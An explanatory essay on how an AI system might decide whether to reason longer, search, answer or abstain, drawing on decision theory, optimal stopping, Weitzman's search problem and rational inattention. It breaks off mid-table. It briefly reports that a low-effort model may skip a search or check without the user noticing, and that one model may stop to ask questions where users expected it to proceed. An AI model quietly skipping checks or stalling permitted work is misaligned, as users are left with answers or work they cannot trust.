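# When should an AI system spend more computation before answering or abstaining?

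## What is an AI system choosing between when it decides how long to think?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers a question by generating text. Current models can answer at once, or they can first write out pages of working, search the web or run a program. They can also reply that they do not know. These options differ in what they cost, how long they take and how likely they are to produce a right answer. Choosing among them is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to act when outcomes are uncertain. Statisticians and economists worked on versions of this problem long before language models existed. A doctor faces much the same choice when deciding whether to treat a patient now, order another test or refer the case to a specialist.

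### What the computation consists of

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic estimates that a token for its Claude models is about 3.5 characters of English, so a page of 3,000 characters is about 850 tokens. The model generates its output one token at a time. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so the token count is a reasonable measure of the computation used.

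Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates before its answer. The model uses them to break the problem into parts and try an approach, and it may switch to another. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning tokens from developers but bills them as output, and says that a request may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. A sample bill in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an older version of the same guide, lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, leaving less than a seventh for the visible answer.

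Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while producing an answer, rather than during training. A system can spend it on longer reasoning. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a method that forces longer reasoning by appending a cue such as "Wait" to the model's text, after which the model continues and re-examines what it has written. The system can instead have the model attempt the same question several times independently. Under majority voting, the system returns the most frequent answer, so if three of five attempts at a sum give 42, it returns 42. Under best-of-N, a separate scorer grades N attempts and the system returns the one with the highest grade.

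Longer reasoning keeps the user waiting, while independent attempts can run in parallel, so they multiply the compute used but add little delay. Voting among those attempts works only if the right answer is also the most common one, and best-of-N needs a scorer that can recognise a right answer. Both methods need many attempts on hard questions. If one attempt in ten succeeds, it takes ten attempts on average to get a right answer, and if one in a thousand succeeds, it takes a thousand. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that once the easy problems are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more compute. The paper therefore argues for putting more work into individual answers, but that doesn't always help either. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) holds that no strategy is best everywhere, and one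 of the voting schemes it describes counts only the shortest attempts.

A tool call is text in a set format that asks an outside program to do something, such as search the web, query a database or run code. When a developer supplies the tool, the developer's application runs it and returns the result to the model, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains. A tool can bring in facts that the model does not have and could not work out by reasoning, such as last night's football scores. Tool calls also have different drawbacks from reasoning. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), a paper on how many tools to give a model, counts the exposure of private data and the extra material the model has to read, as well as money.

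Abstention means declining to answer, by saying "I don't know" or by passing the question to a person or another system. Asking the user a clarifying question is a borderline case. It postpones the answer, but it also brings in new information and takes the user's time, so it is probably best treated as a tool call to the user. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model before November 2026, to ask such questions when the reply could change the result. OpenAI concedes that the model may therefore stop where a user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

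### The four actions

At any point before it has replied, then, a system can do one of four things:

- **Answer** with its present best answer.
- **Continue** computing, by reasoning further or making another attempt.
- **Call a tool** and read the result.
- **Abstain.**

An AI system can stop by answering or abstaining, or it can keep thinking or call a tool. If it keeps thinking or calls a tool, it then faces the same four options again, with more information and less time or money left.

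An AI system "decides" how long to think partly through the tokens its model generates. The model stops reasoning when it generates the token that closes its reasoning instead of another reasoning token, and it calls a tool when it generates the text of a call. Its training shaped how likely each of these is in a given situation. People and other programs also control part of the choice. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* distinguishes manual scaling, in which a developer sets a quantity such as the number of attempts in advance, from natural scaling, in which the model determines the amount. *Scores Are Not Decisions* describes a small add-on that runs before the model starts work. It goes down a ranked list of tools and, at each point, compares the value of stopping with the value of the best way to continue.

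### What the choice depends on

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a system's confidence *p*, the probability it assigns to its current best answer being right, is 0.6. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −2 and an abstention 0, the expected value of answering now is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so saying "I don't know" would be better than answering now.

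Now suppose that further reasoning would lead to an answer with a 0.8 chance of being right, and a web search would lead to one with a 0.9 chance. On the same scale, the penalty is 0.05 for reasoning and 0.2 for searching. Reasoning first is then worth 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, and searching first is worth 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the system should search. The table gives the same sums for other payoffs. In its urgent cases, delay does more harm, and the penalties rise to 0.3 for reasoning and 0.5 for searching.

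| Situation | Answer now | Reason further | Search | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer counts −2, no hurry | −0.2 | 0.35 | **0.5** | 0 |
| Wrong answer counts 0, no hurry | 0.6 | **0.75** | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wrong answer counts 0, urgent | **0.6** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong answer counts −5, urgent | −1.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | **0** |

The system knows exactly the same in every row, and the best action is different each time. (The sums are simplified in one respect. They have the system answer after its one extra step, whereas a real system could reason for a while, find itself still unsure and abstain then.)

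Deciding how long a model should think requires estimates of its present confidence and of how much another step would improve the answer, along with the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstaining, and the money and time that step would take. The difficulty of the question alone is not enough. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. It argues that uncertainty and cost jointly determine which decisions are best, and that researchers have seldom treated the two together. Money and delay are both easy to measure (delay, for example, as the time to first token, which is the wait before a response begins), but they come in different units. Somebody has to decide what a minute of waiting is worth, and a student checking homework will value it differently from a trader.

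Confidence can guide the choice only if it is accurate. A calibrated system gets 80% of questions right when it states a confidence of 0.8. If it gets only 60% of them right, then under the payoffs in the first row of the table, its stated confidence implies an average of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 per answer, but the actual average is −0.2. The system would therefore answer questions on which it should have searched or abstained. An underconfident system would waste effort searching for facts that the model already had right.

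Calibration is also not enough by itself. A model that gets 60% of a test right and assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify which questions deserve more computation.

### Who pays

The calculations so far include a cost but don't distinguish who bears it. In practice, it affects the user, the provider and the model differently.

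Most of the burdens in these sums fall on users, who wait for the answer, face the consequences if it is wrong, and pay for the tokens if they buy them directly. For subscribers to the Claude app, higher effort uses up usage limits faster, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. The person waiting may not have chosen the effort level, because a company administrator can turn off particular levels for staff or preset one for every new chat.

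The provider runs the hardware, sets the prices and chooses the default settings. It also trains the model, which partly determines how much the model computes when nobody instructs it.

A model does not pay for its tokens, so their cost can affect how long it thinks only through its training or instructions. If the training reward included a length penalty, a deduction for each token used, the model will tend to write less. If a developer's instructions describe searches as expensive, the model may search less, provided that training has taught it to respond to such statements. Neither effect automatically adjusts to the real price. If a provider halved its charge per token, the same model would reason for just as long.

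*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) separates two questions about tool calls: when a call is warranted, and what models do in practice. The same distinction helps with other computation steps, because a model can behave as it was trained to and still use far too much computation, or too little, from the user's point of view.

### Effort settings in current products

Developers and users influence the choice mainly through an effort setting. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The developer chooses one for a request, and Anthropic's software includes it in the model's prompt. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model still decides for each request whether to think at all, at every level.

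Anthropic calls the effort parameter "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a Claude model still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at higher effort. A separate parameter sets a strict limit on total output, including thinking.

Anthropic says that effort applies to every output token, whether in visible text, thinking or tool calls. The effect on visible text can be slight, and for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model, Anthropic tells developers to control reply length through the prompt instead. At lower effort, the models tend to make fewer tool calls and to combine several operations into one. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, uses tools substantially more in search and coding at high and xhigh effort, and is less ready to search when a developer turns thinking off. The effort setting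 therefore changes two of the four actions at once. A developer who wants shorter reasoning but just as many searches may have to ask for the searches in the prompt.

Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for fast, high-volume work, is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check when it runs at low effort with long agent prompts. A user could easily miss these shortcuts, because an unchecked answer can look just like a checked one.

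Returns diminish at the highest effort levels. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its gain in capability at high, and that max costs more and runs slower than xhigh, "often for only a small gain". With Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, max can lead to overthinking on some tasks. The difference in cost can be large. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked OpenAI's newest flagship for the same drawing, a pelican riding a bicycle, at different levels, and paid 11.55 cents at high, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max. The drawing at max was the most detailed. Whether the added detail was worth 71 cents more than xhigh depends on what the drawing was for, and one drawing per level is weak evidence of the typical cost ratio.

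OpenAI's equivalent setting, reasoning effort, uses the same five level names, and some models add two lower levels, "none" and "minimal". GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026, don't accept "none". Anthropic likewise offers no way to turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI describes its setting more narrowly than Anthropic does, as a guide to how much the model should think. Its models also vary their reasoning within a level, using fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Some of them have a separate "pro" mode that does more work at any given effort level, and OpenAI bills for all of that work.

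OpenAI also has a hard cap on output. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the developer pays for the reasoning but receives no visible answer. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when first trying these models.

Both companies leave developers to judge whether more computation is worthwhile. OpenAI's advice for GPT-6.1 Terra, one of its cheaper models, is to start at medium and go higher if the better quality is worth the added time and tokens. Developers have to make this expected-value comparison by testing settings on sample tasks. The model receives only the chosen setting, a single word that doesn't specify how harmful a wrong answer would be or how valuable an "I don't know" would be. A quiz game and a medical reference service might both run at medium, so developers who want the model to treat errors differently have to say so in the prompt.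 The same setting can also mean different things for different models. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Claude Sonnet 5, and it advises developers to rerun their tests before carrying a setting over.

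## When is one more step of computation worth its cost?

In the previous section's calculations, the system always answered after its one extra step, whatever the result. A real system can choose what to do after seeing the result, and checking an answer is valuable only because of that choice.

### What a check is worth

Take again the system with a confidence of 0.6 and payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Its best action now is to abstain, since answering is worth −0.2. Suppose it can check the answer, for instance by putting a solution back into the original equation, and that the check will leave its confidence at either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chance. (The two have to average 0.6. A system that expected a check to raise its confidence on average ought to be more confident already.)

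At 0.9, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. At 0.3, answering is worth 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1, so the system abstains and gets 0. The average of 0.7 and 0 is 0.35. The check improves the expected result from 0 to 0.35, so the system should buy it at any price below 0.35. In general:

*value of computation = expected value of the best action after the step − value of the best action now*

The step is worth taking if this exceeds its cost *c*. Some papers, such as *Learning to select computations* (2017), subtract the cost within the definition. Under that definition, the check would have a value of 0.25 if it cost 0.1.

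Suppose instead that the system cannot abstain and has no other answer to offer. Before the check, answering is worth −0.2. After it, the system gives the same answer whatever the result, and the average of 0.7 and −1.1 is again −0.2. The check is therefore worth nothing, even though it gives the system much better information about whether it is right. If the system must still answer but the question is yes-or-no, it can switch answers, because a confidence of 0.3 in "yes" is a confidence of 0.7 in "no". Switching to "no" is then worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the average after the check is 0.4 and the check is worth 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6.

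More computation can be worthless to a confident system, just as it is to one with no alternative. If the system's confidence is 0.95 and a check could lower that only to 0.8, it would answer either way, so the check is worth nothing however little computation it takes. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), which summarizes a book chapter by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, lists this as one of two situations in which computation is pointless. The other is when the loss from taking more time exceeds the gain.

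Checking this one answer can raise the average score to at most 0.6. A perfect check would reveal whether the answer was right, so the system would score 1 in the 60% of cases where it was and abstain in the rest.

### From information to computation

In Ronald Howard's information value theory (1966), a piece of information is worth as much as it improves the decision. For example, if you are betting on a sports match, the value of knowing the result is the most you would pay a fortune teller for it (UBC Wiki). In *Selecting Computations* (2014), Hay, Russell and colleagues trace the theory's extension to computation back to 1968, when James Matheson applied Howard's idea to the choice of computations and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess.

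When a chess program chooses a move, the result of a search works just like an observation. The rules and the position already determine the best move in principle, so searching adds no new fact about the world, but the program doesn't have the result until it has done the search.

Between 1988 and 1991, Russell and Wefald developed rational metareasoning, the theory of choosing which reasoning to do, and applied it to a program that played Othello. In the modern formulation, a state is what the system currently believes, and each computation changes that state but uses resources. The system can stop at any point and take the action that looks best. The value of a computation therefore depends substantially on what the system might sensibly compute afterwards.

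### Wald's two boundaries

Part of the theory of stopping comes from older work in statistics. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard test fixed the number of rounds in advance, for example at 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer could often see long before the end which design was better. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then government statisticians, couldn't solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald. He developed sequential analysis, in which the tester accepts one hypothesis, accepts the other or observes again after every observation. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of all tests that are at least as accurate.

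The same reasoning applies to a system that can check its answer repeatedly. Suppose each check is weaker than the one above, so that a right answer passes two times in three and a wrong answer one time in three. Each pass doubles the odds that the answer is right, and each failure halves them. Starting from a confidence of 0.6, one pass raises it to 0.75 and two raise it to 0.86, while one failure lowers it to 0.43 and two lower it to 0.27. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −2 and abstaining 0, answering beats abstaining once confidence is above two thirds. The table gives the best stopping rule for four penalties per check, with the same starting confidence.

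| Cost per check | Abstain on reaching | Answer on reaching | Average number of checks | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | (abstain at once) | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 14.1 | 0.42 |

The best rule is always to answer when confidence is high, abstain when it is low and keep checking in between. Near either end, only a run of contrary results would change the action, and such a run is too unlikely to justify another check. As the penalty per check falls, smaller chances of changing the action become worth pursuing, so the thresholds for answering and abstaining move apart. With a penalty of 0.05 per check, the system should stop and answer at a confidence of 0.86, even though one such answer in seven is wrong, because the penalty for further checks would exceed the benefit of catching more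 errors.

Whether to run another check depends only on the system's present confidence, not on how many checks it has already run. If passes and failures alternate, its confidence can stay in the middle range for a long time, and the system can spend more computation on a question than the answer was worth, even while following the best possible rule. But Hay and Russell's paper proves that the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*, which here is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. The actual average in that row is well below 12.

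The table assumes that the checks' errors are independent. But a model that rereads its own proof may miss the same gap every time, in which case a third pass provides much weaker evidence than the first. The table also applies the same penalty to every check, whereas the theory of rational inattention bases the penalty on how much uncertainty falls.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

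Finding these boundaries exactly requires considering every sequence of future checks. A shortcut called the myopic rule compares stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping.

Suppose the system could test its answer by writing a short program and running it. Writing the program costs 0.1 and leaves the confidence at 0.6. Running it costs another 0.1 and moves the confidence to 0.9 or 0.3. Under the myopic rule, the system looks only one step ahead, finds a cost of 0.1 and no gain, and abstains. But the two steps together have an expected gain of 0.35 and a cost of 0.2, so taking both is worth 0.15. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, gives a smaller example in which the reward is 1 for stopping now, 0 for stopping one step later and 2 for stopping two steps later. Under the myopic rule, the system stops now and gets 1 instead of 2.

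The same failure occurs in the table, where it is harder to spot. If each check carries a penalty of 0.05, a system at 0.43 should keep checking. Passing one check would only bring it back to 0.60, where it would still abstain, so the next check has no value on its own. But passing several could raise it to 0.86, and that possibility is worth about 0.02 after subtracting the penalties.

The myopic rule can err only by stopping too early. If one more step is worth its cost by itself, then taking that step and stopping afterward beats stopping now, so the best policy also continues. A system can therefore follow the myopic rule until it calls for stopping, and only then do the harder calculation of looking two or three steps ahead. According to the textbook chapter, looking one step ahead is usually enough if the rule, once it calls for stopping, would keep doing so whatever happened next.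 Computations with steadily shrinking returns tend to meet this condition. Work on a hard proof often doesn't, because many pages may bring no visible progress before the idea that solves it.

Hay and colleagues measured the loss in simulations of a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates. Soon no single trial could change the myopic rule's choice, and its results stopped improving. Their "blinkered" rule, which looks as far ahead as necessary but considers trials of only one option at a time, did significantly better than every other rule they tested.

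### Pandora's box

A system can often choose among several computations, such as a small model, a large model and a search, so it has to decide what order to run them in as well as when to stop. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. In his problem, Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing a reward. She knows the probability distribution of each reward but must pay a fee to open the box and see it. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes and keeps the best single reward she has found.

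Weitzman's solution gives every box a reservation value *z*, which solves the equation

*expected amount by which the reward exceeds z = cost of opening the box*

If Pandora already holds a reward worth exactly *z*, the box's reservation value, opening the box gains her nothing on average. She should open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop when she holds a reward above the reservation values of all the unopened boxes. Each reservation value depends only on its own box, so she never has to compare whole sequences of openings.

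If a box costs *c* to open and holds a prize *R* with probability *p*, and is otherwise empty, its reservation value is *R* − *c*/*p*. Suppose a program can test whether an answer is right, and a right answer is worth 1. A small model succeeds 30% of the time at a cost of 0.03, and a large one succeeds 80% of the time at a cost of 0.2. Their reservation values are 1 − 0.03/0.3 = 0.9 and 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, so the system should try the small model first. Using the large model only if the small one fails has an expected net value of 0.69, compared with 0.65 for the reverse order.

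The option worth less by itself can be the better one to try first. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies. One costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chance. The other costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, the safe technology is worth 55.5 by itself and the risky one 19.7. But the company should develop the risky one first, which gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the safe one. If the risky technology succeeds, the company can stop searching, and if it fails, the company can still develop the safe one. For the same reason, how bad an option's worst outcomes are does not affect its place in the order.

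Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions, and several of them fail for AI systems. The rule assumes that rewards are independent, but when one model fails on a question, the next is more likely to fail too. It also assumes that Pandora must open a box before taking what is in it, but a system can give an answer it has never checked. Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, point out that without this requirement the problem becomes NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient way to solve it exactly. Deadlines can also undermine the rule, and chatbot users nearly always impose one, since they eventually give up and leave. *A $1/2$-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) constructs a two-box case in which Weitzman's order does arbitrarily badly compared with opening the other box first and accepting its contents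 at once.

### Repeated samples with unknown rewards

Each attempt in best-of-N sampling can be treated as one of a set of identical boxes. Their order doesn't matter, so Weitzman's rule reduces to drawing until a sample's score exceeds the reservation value that all the boxes share. Computing that value requires the distribution of scores, which a system doesn't have for a new question. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) presents a method that estimates the distribution while sampling.

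Their algorithm keeps an upper confidence bound on the reservation value, which the true value is unlikely to exceed given the scores so far. Sampling stops when the best score passes that bound. The bound starts high because there are few scores, which protects against stopping before the system has learned how good a response could be. It then falls towards the true value as samples accumulate. They prove that for exponential distributions, the loss from not knowing the distribution at the start is roughly the average reward of a single sample, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the bounds hold.

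Reward models, which are trained to grade responses, produce scores in very different ranges on different prompts, so a score that is excellent for one request may be mediocre for another. The authors therefore estimate the score that only the top 1% of responses to a prompt would reach, and use it as a benchmark. They then convert each response's score to an acceptance rate, which is 1 if the score meets the benchmark and otherwise twice the estimated probability that a judge would prefer the response to one at the benchmark. This lets a developer set a single threshold, across all prompts, for how much expected improvement justifies another sample.

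Kalayci and her co-authors tested the method on 200 prompts, 100 from each of two public datasets, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For each of the 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model, they generated 960 responses and replayed them in 100 random orders. To reach the same acceptance rate as Best-of-N, the adaptive method needed 15% to 35% fewer samples at targets of 0.75 or higher, with the largest savings at the highest targets. With the same average number of samples, it found a higher-scoring response than Best-of-N more than 54% of the time at most of the cost levels, counting a tie as half a win.

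The comparison was fairly favorable to Best-of-N, because the authors chose the matching N separately for each prompt. The savings came from stopping when an early sample scored well, and a developer who now uses one N for every prompt would probably save more. A larger limitation is that the experiment measures quality by the reward model's score, so where the reward model gives a wrong answer the highest score, the method will reach that wrong answer with fewer samples. The models were also small, though the stopping rule doesn't depend on their size.

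### Deciding whether to think also takes thought

Estimating the value of a step itself takes computation. Deciding whether that estimate is worth making requires another estimate, and so on without end, so a system that tried to settle all these questions before acting would never act. This objection is strongest against the ideal that Good called Type II rationality, in which an agent works out the optimal way to use its computation before it does anything else. Hay and Russell show that even a simple case can take a lot of computation. When an agent chooses between one option of known value and one with an unknown success rate, the time needed to find the best policy for when to stop simulating grows with the square of 1/*c*, where *c* is the penalty for each simulation. If the penalty is halved, finding that policy takes four times as long.

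An approximation can reduce the computation needed to decide whether to continue. Hay and colleagues modified a program for playing Go on a small board so that it used little more than averages and counts to calculate an upper limit on the value of simulating another game. It stopped simulating when that limit fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. Against the same program with its usual rule, it won up to 64% of games at 10,000 simulations per move. In Kalayci and colleagues' method, a single processor core can recompute the stopping threshold more than 100 times a second, so each update takes negligible time compared with generating a response.

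A system can also learn in advance how to decide what to compute, rather than deliberating about it each time. *Learning to select computations* treats this choice as a decision problem for which a system can learn a policy beforehand and then apply it. A language model does something similar when it ends its reasoning without separately calculating whether to continue, because it learned during training when to stop. Developers can also train a separate estimator to predict whether more thinking will be worthwhile.

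Fisch and colleagues accept the objection and include a penalty for the estimate itself. Their router sends each question to one of several models. It starts with a rough estimate of how well each model would do, based on similar past questions, and can compute a better one. On mathematics problems, it does this by reading the first 20 tokens of a model's reasoning. They measured loss as the reward lost through poor choices plus the penalty for estimating, averaged over a range of penalties. Using only the rough estimate lost 0.117 per question. Always computing the better estimate raised the loss to 0.128, while computing it only when its expected value exceeded the penalty lowered the loss to 0.105. The better estimate helps mainly when the options look close. A simple rule that computed it in those cases also lost 0.105, although it relied on the full method to determine how many times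 to do so.

None of this makes a system optimal at every level, and given the regress argument, probably no system can be. In practice, the chain of estimates can end as soon as the next one would take more computation than it could save. This happens early when the step being evaluated is a whole new response or a web search and the estimate takes only a few arithmetic operations.

### When free information hurts

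A well-known theorem in decision theory holds that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. After learning something, an agent can still take the action it would have taken anyway, which is worth the same on average as before. It switches only when another action looks better, so its expected value can rise but not fall. The value of computation in the formula above is therefore never negative before subtracting costs.

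The proof assumes that the agent interprets the result correctly. Suppose the check in the running example is uninformative, so that the answer is right 60% of the time whatever the result, but the system still moves its confidence to 0.9 or 0.3. Half the time it will answer, with a true expected value of −0.2, and half the time it will abstain, so the free check lowers its expected value by 0.1.

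The agent must also be able to keep its first choice. If extra reasoning turns one right answer in ten into a wrong one and corrects one wrong answer in twenty, a system that starts at 60% right ends at 56%. An ideal reasoner would notice that the revisions do harm and ignore them, but a model that always gives its latest answer does not. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, proposes counting such right-to-wrong flips whenever a system feeds early results into its final answer. Fisch and her co-authors note that irrelevant retrieved documents may also make a model's answer worse. UBC Wiki defines the value of information for a "non-forgetting" decision-maker, and a model fails that condition too if long reasoning pushes earlier findings out of the text it can read.

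Computing during otherwise idle time can still delay the answer. Zhang gives a toy example in which a system receives a passage over four seconds and the question only at the end. If it waits for the question, its answer is ready after 5.25 seconds. If it guesses the question early and correctly, the answer is ready after 4.5 seconds. If it guesses wrong, it has to detect the mistake and start again, so the answer is ready after 5.5 seconds.

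## What does the theory of rational inattention add?

Wald's tester decides how many rounds to fire, but every round provides the same kind of evidence. In the theory of rational inattention, agents choose what to learn as well as how much. As Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, an employer who must accept or reject a job applicant needs to know only whether the applicant is good enough. Learning how far the applicant is above or below that standard would take effort without changing the decision.

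The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory to explain why people and firms react slowly to economic news. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, so they have to choose which information to send through it. Many later papers replace the fixed limit with a penalty for each unit of information, so people can learn more when more is at stake.

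### Measuring how much an agent learns

Sims took his measure of learning from Claude Shannon's information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty, roughly as the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to remove it. If eight possibilities are equally likely, three well-chosen questions will identify the right one, so the entropy is 3 bits. In general:

*entropy = −Σ P log P*

The sum runs over the possibilities, and *P* is the probability of each. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. For a system answering a yes-or-no question, the entropy is 1 bit at a confidence of 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9, and 0 at certainty.

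Mutual information is the entropy before learning minus the average entropy afterwards. The check in the previous section moved a confidence of 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3. Entropy falls from 0.97 bits to either 0.47 or 0.88, so the check provides about 0.30 bits on average. This measures how much the system learns, but the value of that information depends on the payoffs. A system that has no other answer to give and cannot abstain gets the same 0.30 bits from the check, even though the check is worthless to it.

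### The agent's problem and its solution

A rationally inattentive agent chooses what to learn and how to act on it so as to maximise

*expected payoff − λ × mutual information*

where λ, the information cost, is the price of each unit. The formulas below use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One bit is 0.69 nats, so a bit costs 0.69λ.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved this problem for an agent choosing among a limited number of actions. The agent should never pay to distinguish two findings that lead to the same action. It therefore ends up with one set of beliefs for each action it takes, and the probability that it takes action *i* is

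*Pᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ)*

Here *vᵢ* is the actual payoff of action *i*, and *Pᵢ* is how often the agent takes that action, averaged over all the situations it might be in. If every *Pᵢ* is the same, this is the logit formula, which economists had long used to describe error-prone choices. The agent still makes mistakes, but the more payoff a mistake loses, the rarer it is. Doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as halving λ.

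The overall frequencies are part of the solution and reflect what the agent knew beforehand. If an action looks poor enough in advance, its frequency is zero, and the agent won't take it even when it is the best. In Matějka and McKay's main example, a commuter chooses between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. The train is always worth ½. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0. If exactly one bus is certain to be fast, the commuter finds out which and never takes the train. If information is hard to get, the commuter may ignore the train even when both buses might be slow.

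Adding an option can also lead an agent to choose one it used to ignore. Suppose an agent takes a safe option worth ½ without investigating the alternative, whose value depends on an unknown fact and is probably zero. If the agent is then offered a gamble that wins or loses a large amount depending on the same fact, it has to investigate that fact to decide about the gamble, and sometimes it finds that the ignored alternative is the best choice. So giving an AI system a new action could change how often it uses the old ones, including ones it had never used.

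### Two answers and the option to abstain

Consider a question with two equally likely answers, where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The agent gives each answer half the time overall, so the weights cancel:

*accuracy = e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))*

At λ = 0.5, the agent's accuracy is 0.88. It learns 0.47 bits, and subtracting the penalty of 0.16 for that information leaves a net value of 0.72. Becoming certain would raise the penalty to 0.35 and lower the net value to 0.65, so the agent should accept being wrong about one time in eight.

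Suppose the agent can also abstain for a payoff of *r*. Abstaining requires no learning, so the agent compares *r* with the net value of learning and answering, which is λ ln((1 + e^(1/λ))/2).

| λ | Accuracy if it answers | Bits learned | Abstain if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

At λ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.75, the agent should abstain without thinking, even though it would be right 88% of the time if it did think. If it had already thought, it should answer. With four equally likely answers instead of two, the best accuracy at λ = 0.5 falls to 71%, and abstaining is better when *r* exceeds 0.48.

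When the answers start out equally likely, the agent abstains on all such questions or on none of them. It never investigates and then abstains, because it designs its learning to end in a usable answer. An agent that starts out favoring one answer may investigate and then abstain. At λ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8, it should abstain at once if its confidence in the likelier answer is below 0.62 and answer at once if it is above 0.92. In between, it should learn until its confidence either falls to 0.62, when it should abstain, or rises to 0.92, when it should answer. The formula gives an upper and a lower boundary, as Wald's test does, but derives them from a penalty on information instead of a penalty on each observation.

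### Testing for rational inattention without knowing the cost

An observer usually doesn't know λ, or even whether the agent's costs follow Shannon's formula. In 2015 the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published two conditions that together determine whether any information cost could explain an agent's choices. To check them, the observer needs the payoffs and a record of how often the agent takes each action in each true state. For a language model, the record could be how often it answers "yes", answers "no" or abstains on questions whose answers the tester knows.

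One condition, "no improving action switches", requires the agent to act sensibly on whatever it has learned. If a wrong answer scores −2 and a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers, the model fails this condition no matter how much it learned, because it would do better to abstain on all of those questions.

The other, "no improving attention cycles", concerns whether the agent directs its learning to where it raises payoffs most. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right when a right answer is worth 1, and 80% of similar questions right when it is worth 10. Its average payoffs add up to 0.9 + 8 = 8.9. If it swapped its two ways of investigating, they would add up to 0.8 + 9 = 9.8. The total cost of learning would be the same, so no information cost could make the original pattern optimal. But a model can pass without ever adjusting its effort to the stakes. For example,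 one that gets 85% right at both stakes passes because swapping would gain nothing.

### What step-by-step evidence costs

The theory treats learning as a single choice of what information to acquire, whereas a model that reasons or searches gathers evidence over time. *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information* (Morris and Strack, 2019) connects the two by considering an agent that watches a steady stream of noisy evidence about two possible answers. The expected cost of watching depends only on the agent's initial confidence and the probability of ending at each confidence level, not on which stopping rule produces those probabilities.

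If each moment of watching has the same price, however, the resulting cost is not Shannon's. It is proportional to the expected rise in

*q ln(q/(1 − q)) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q)*

where *q* is the agent's confidence in one of the answers. This quantity grows without limit as *q* approaches certainty, while the reduction in entropy can never exceed the entropy the agent started with. The checks from the previous section, which give the right result two times in three, show the difference. The table starts from a confidence of 0.5 and continues until one of the two answers reaches the confidence shown.

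| Confidence reached | Bits learned | Average number of checks | Checks per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 13 |
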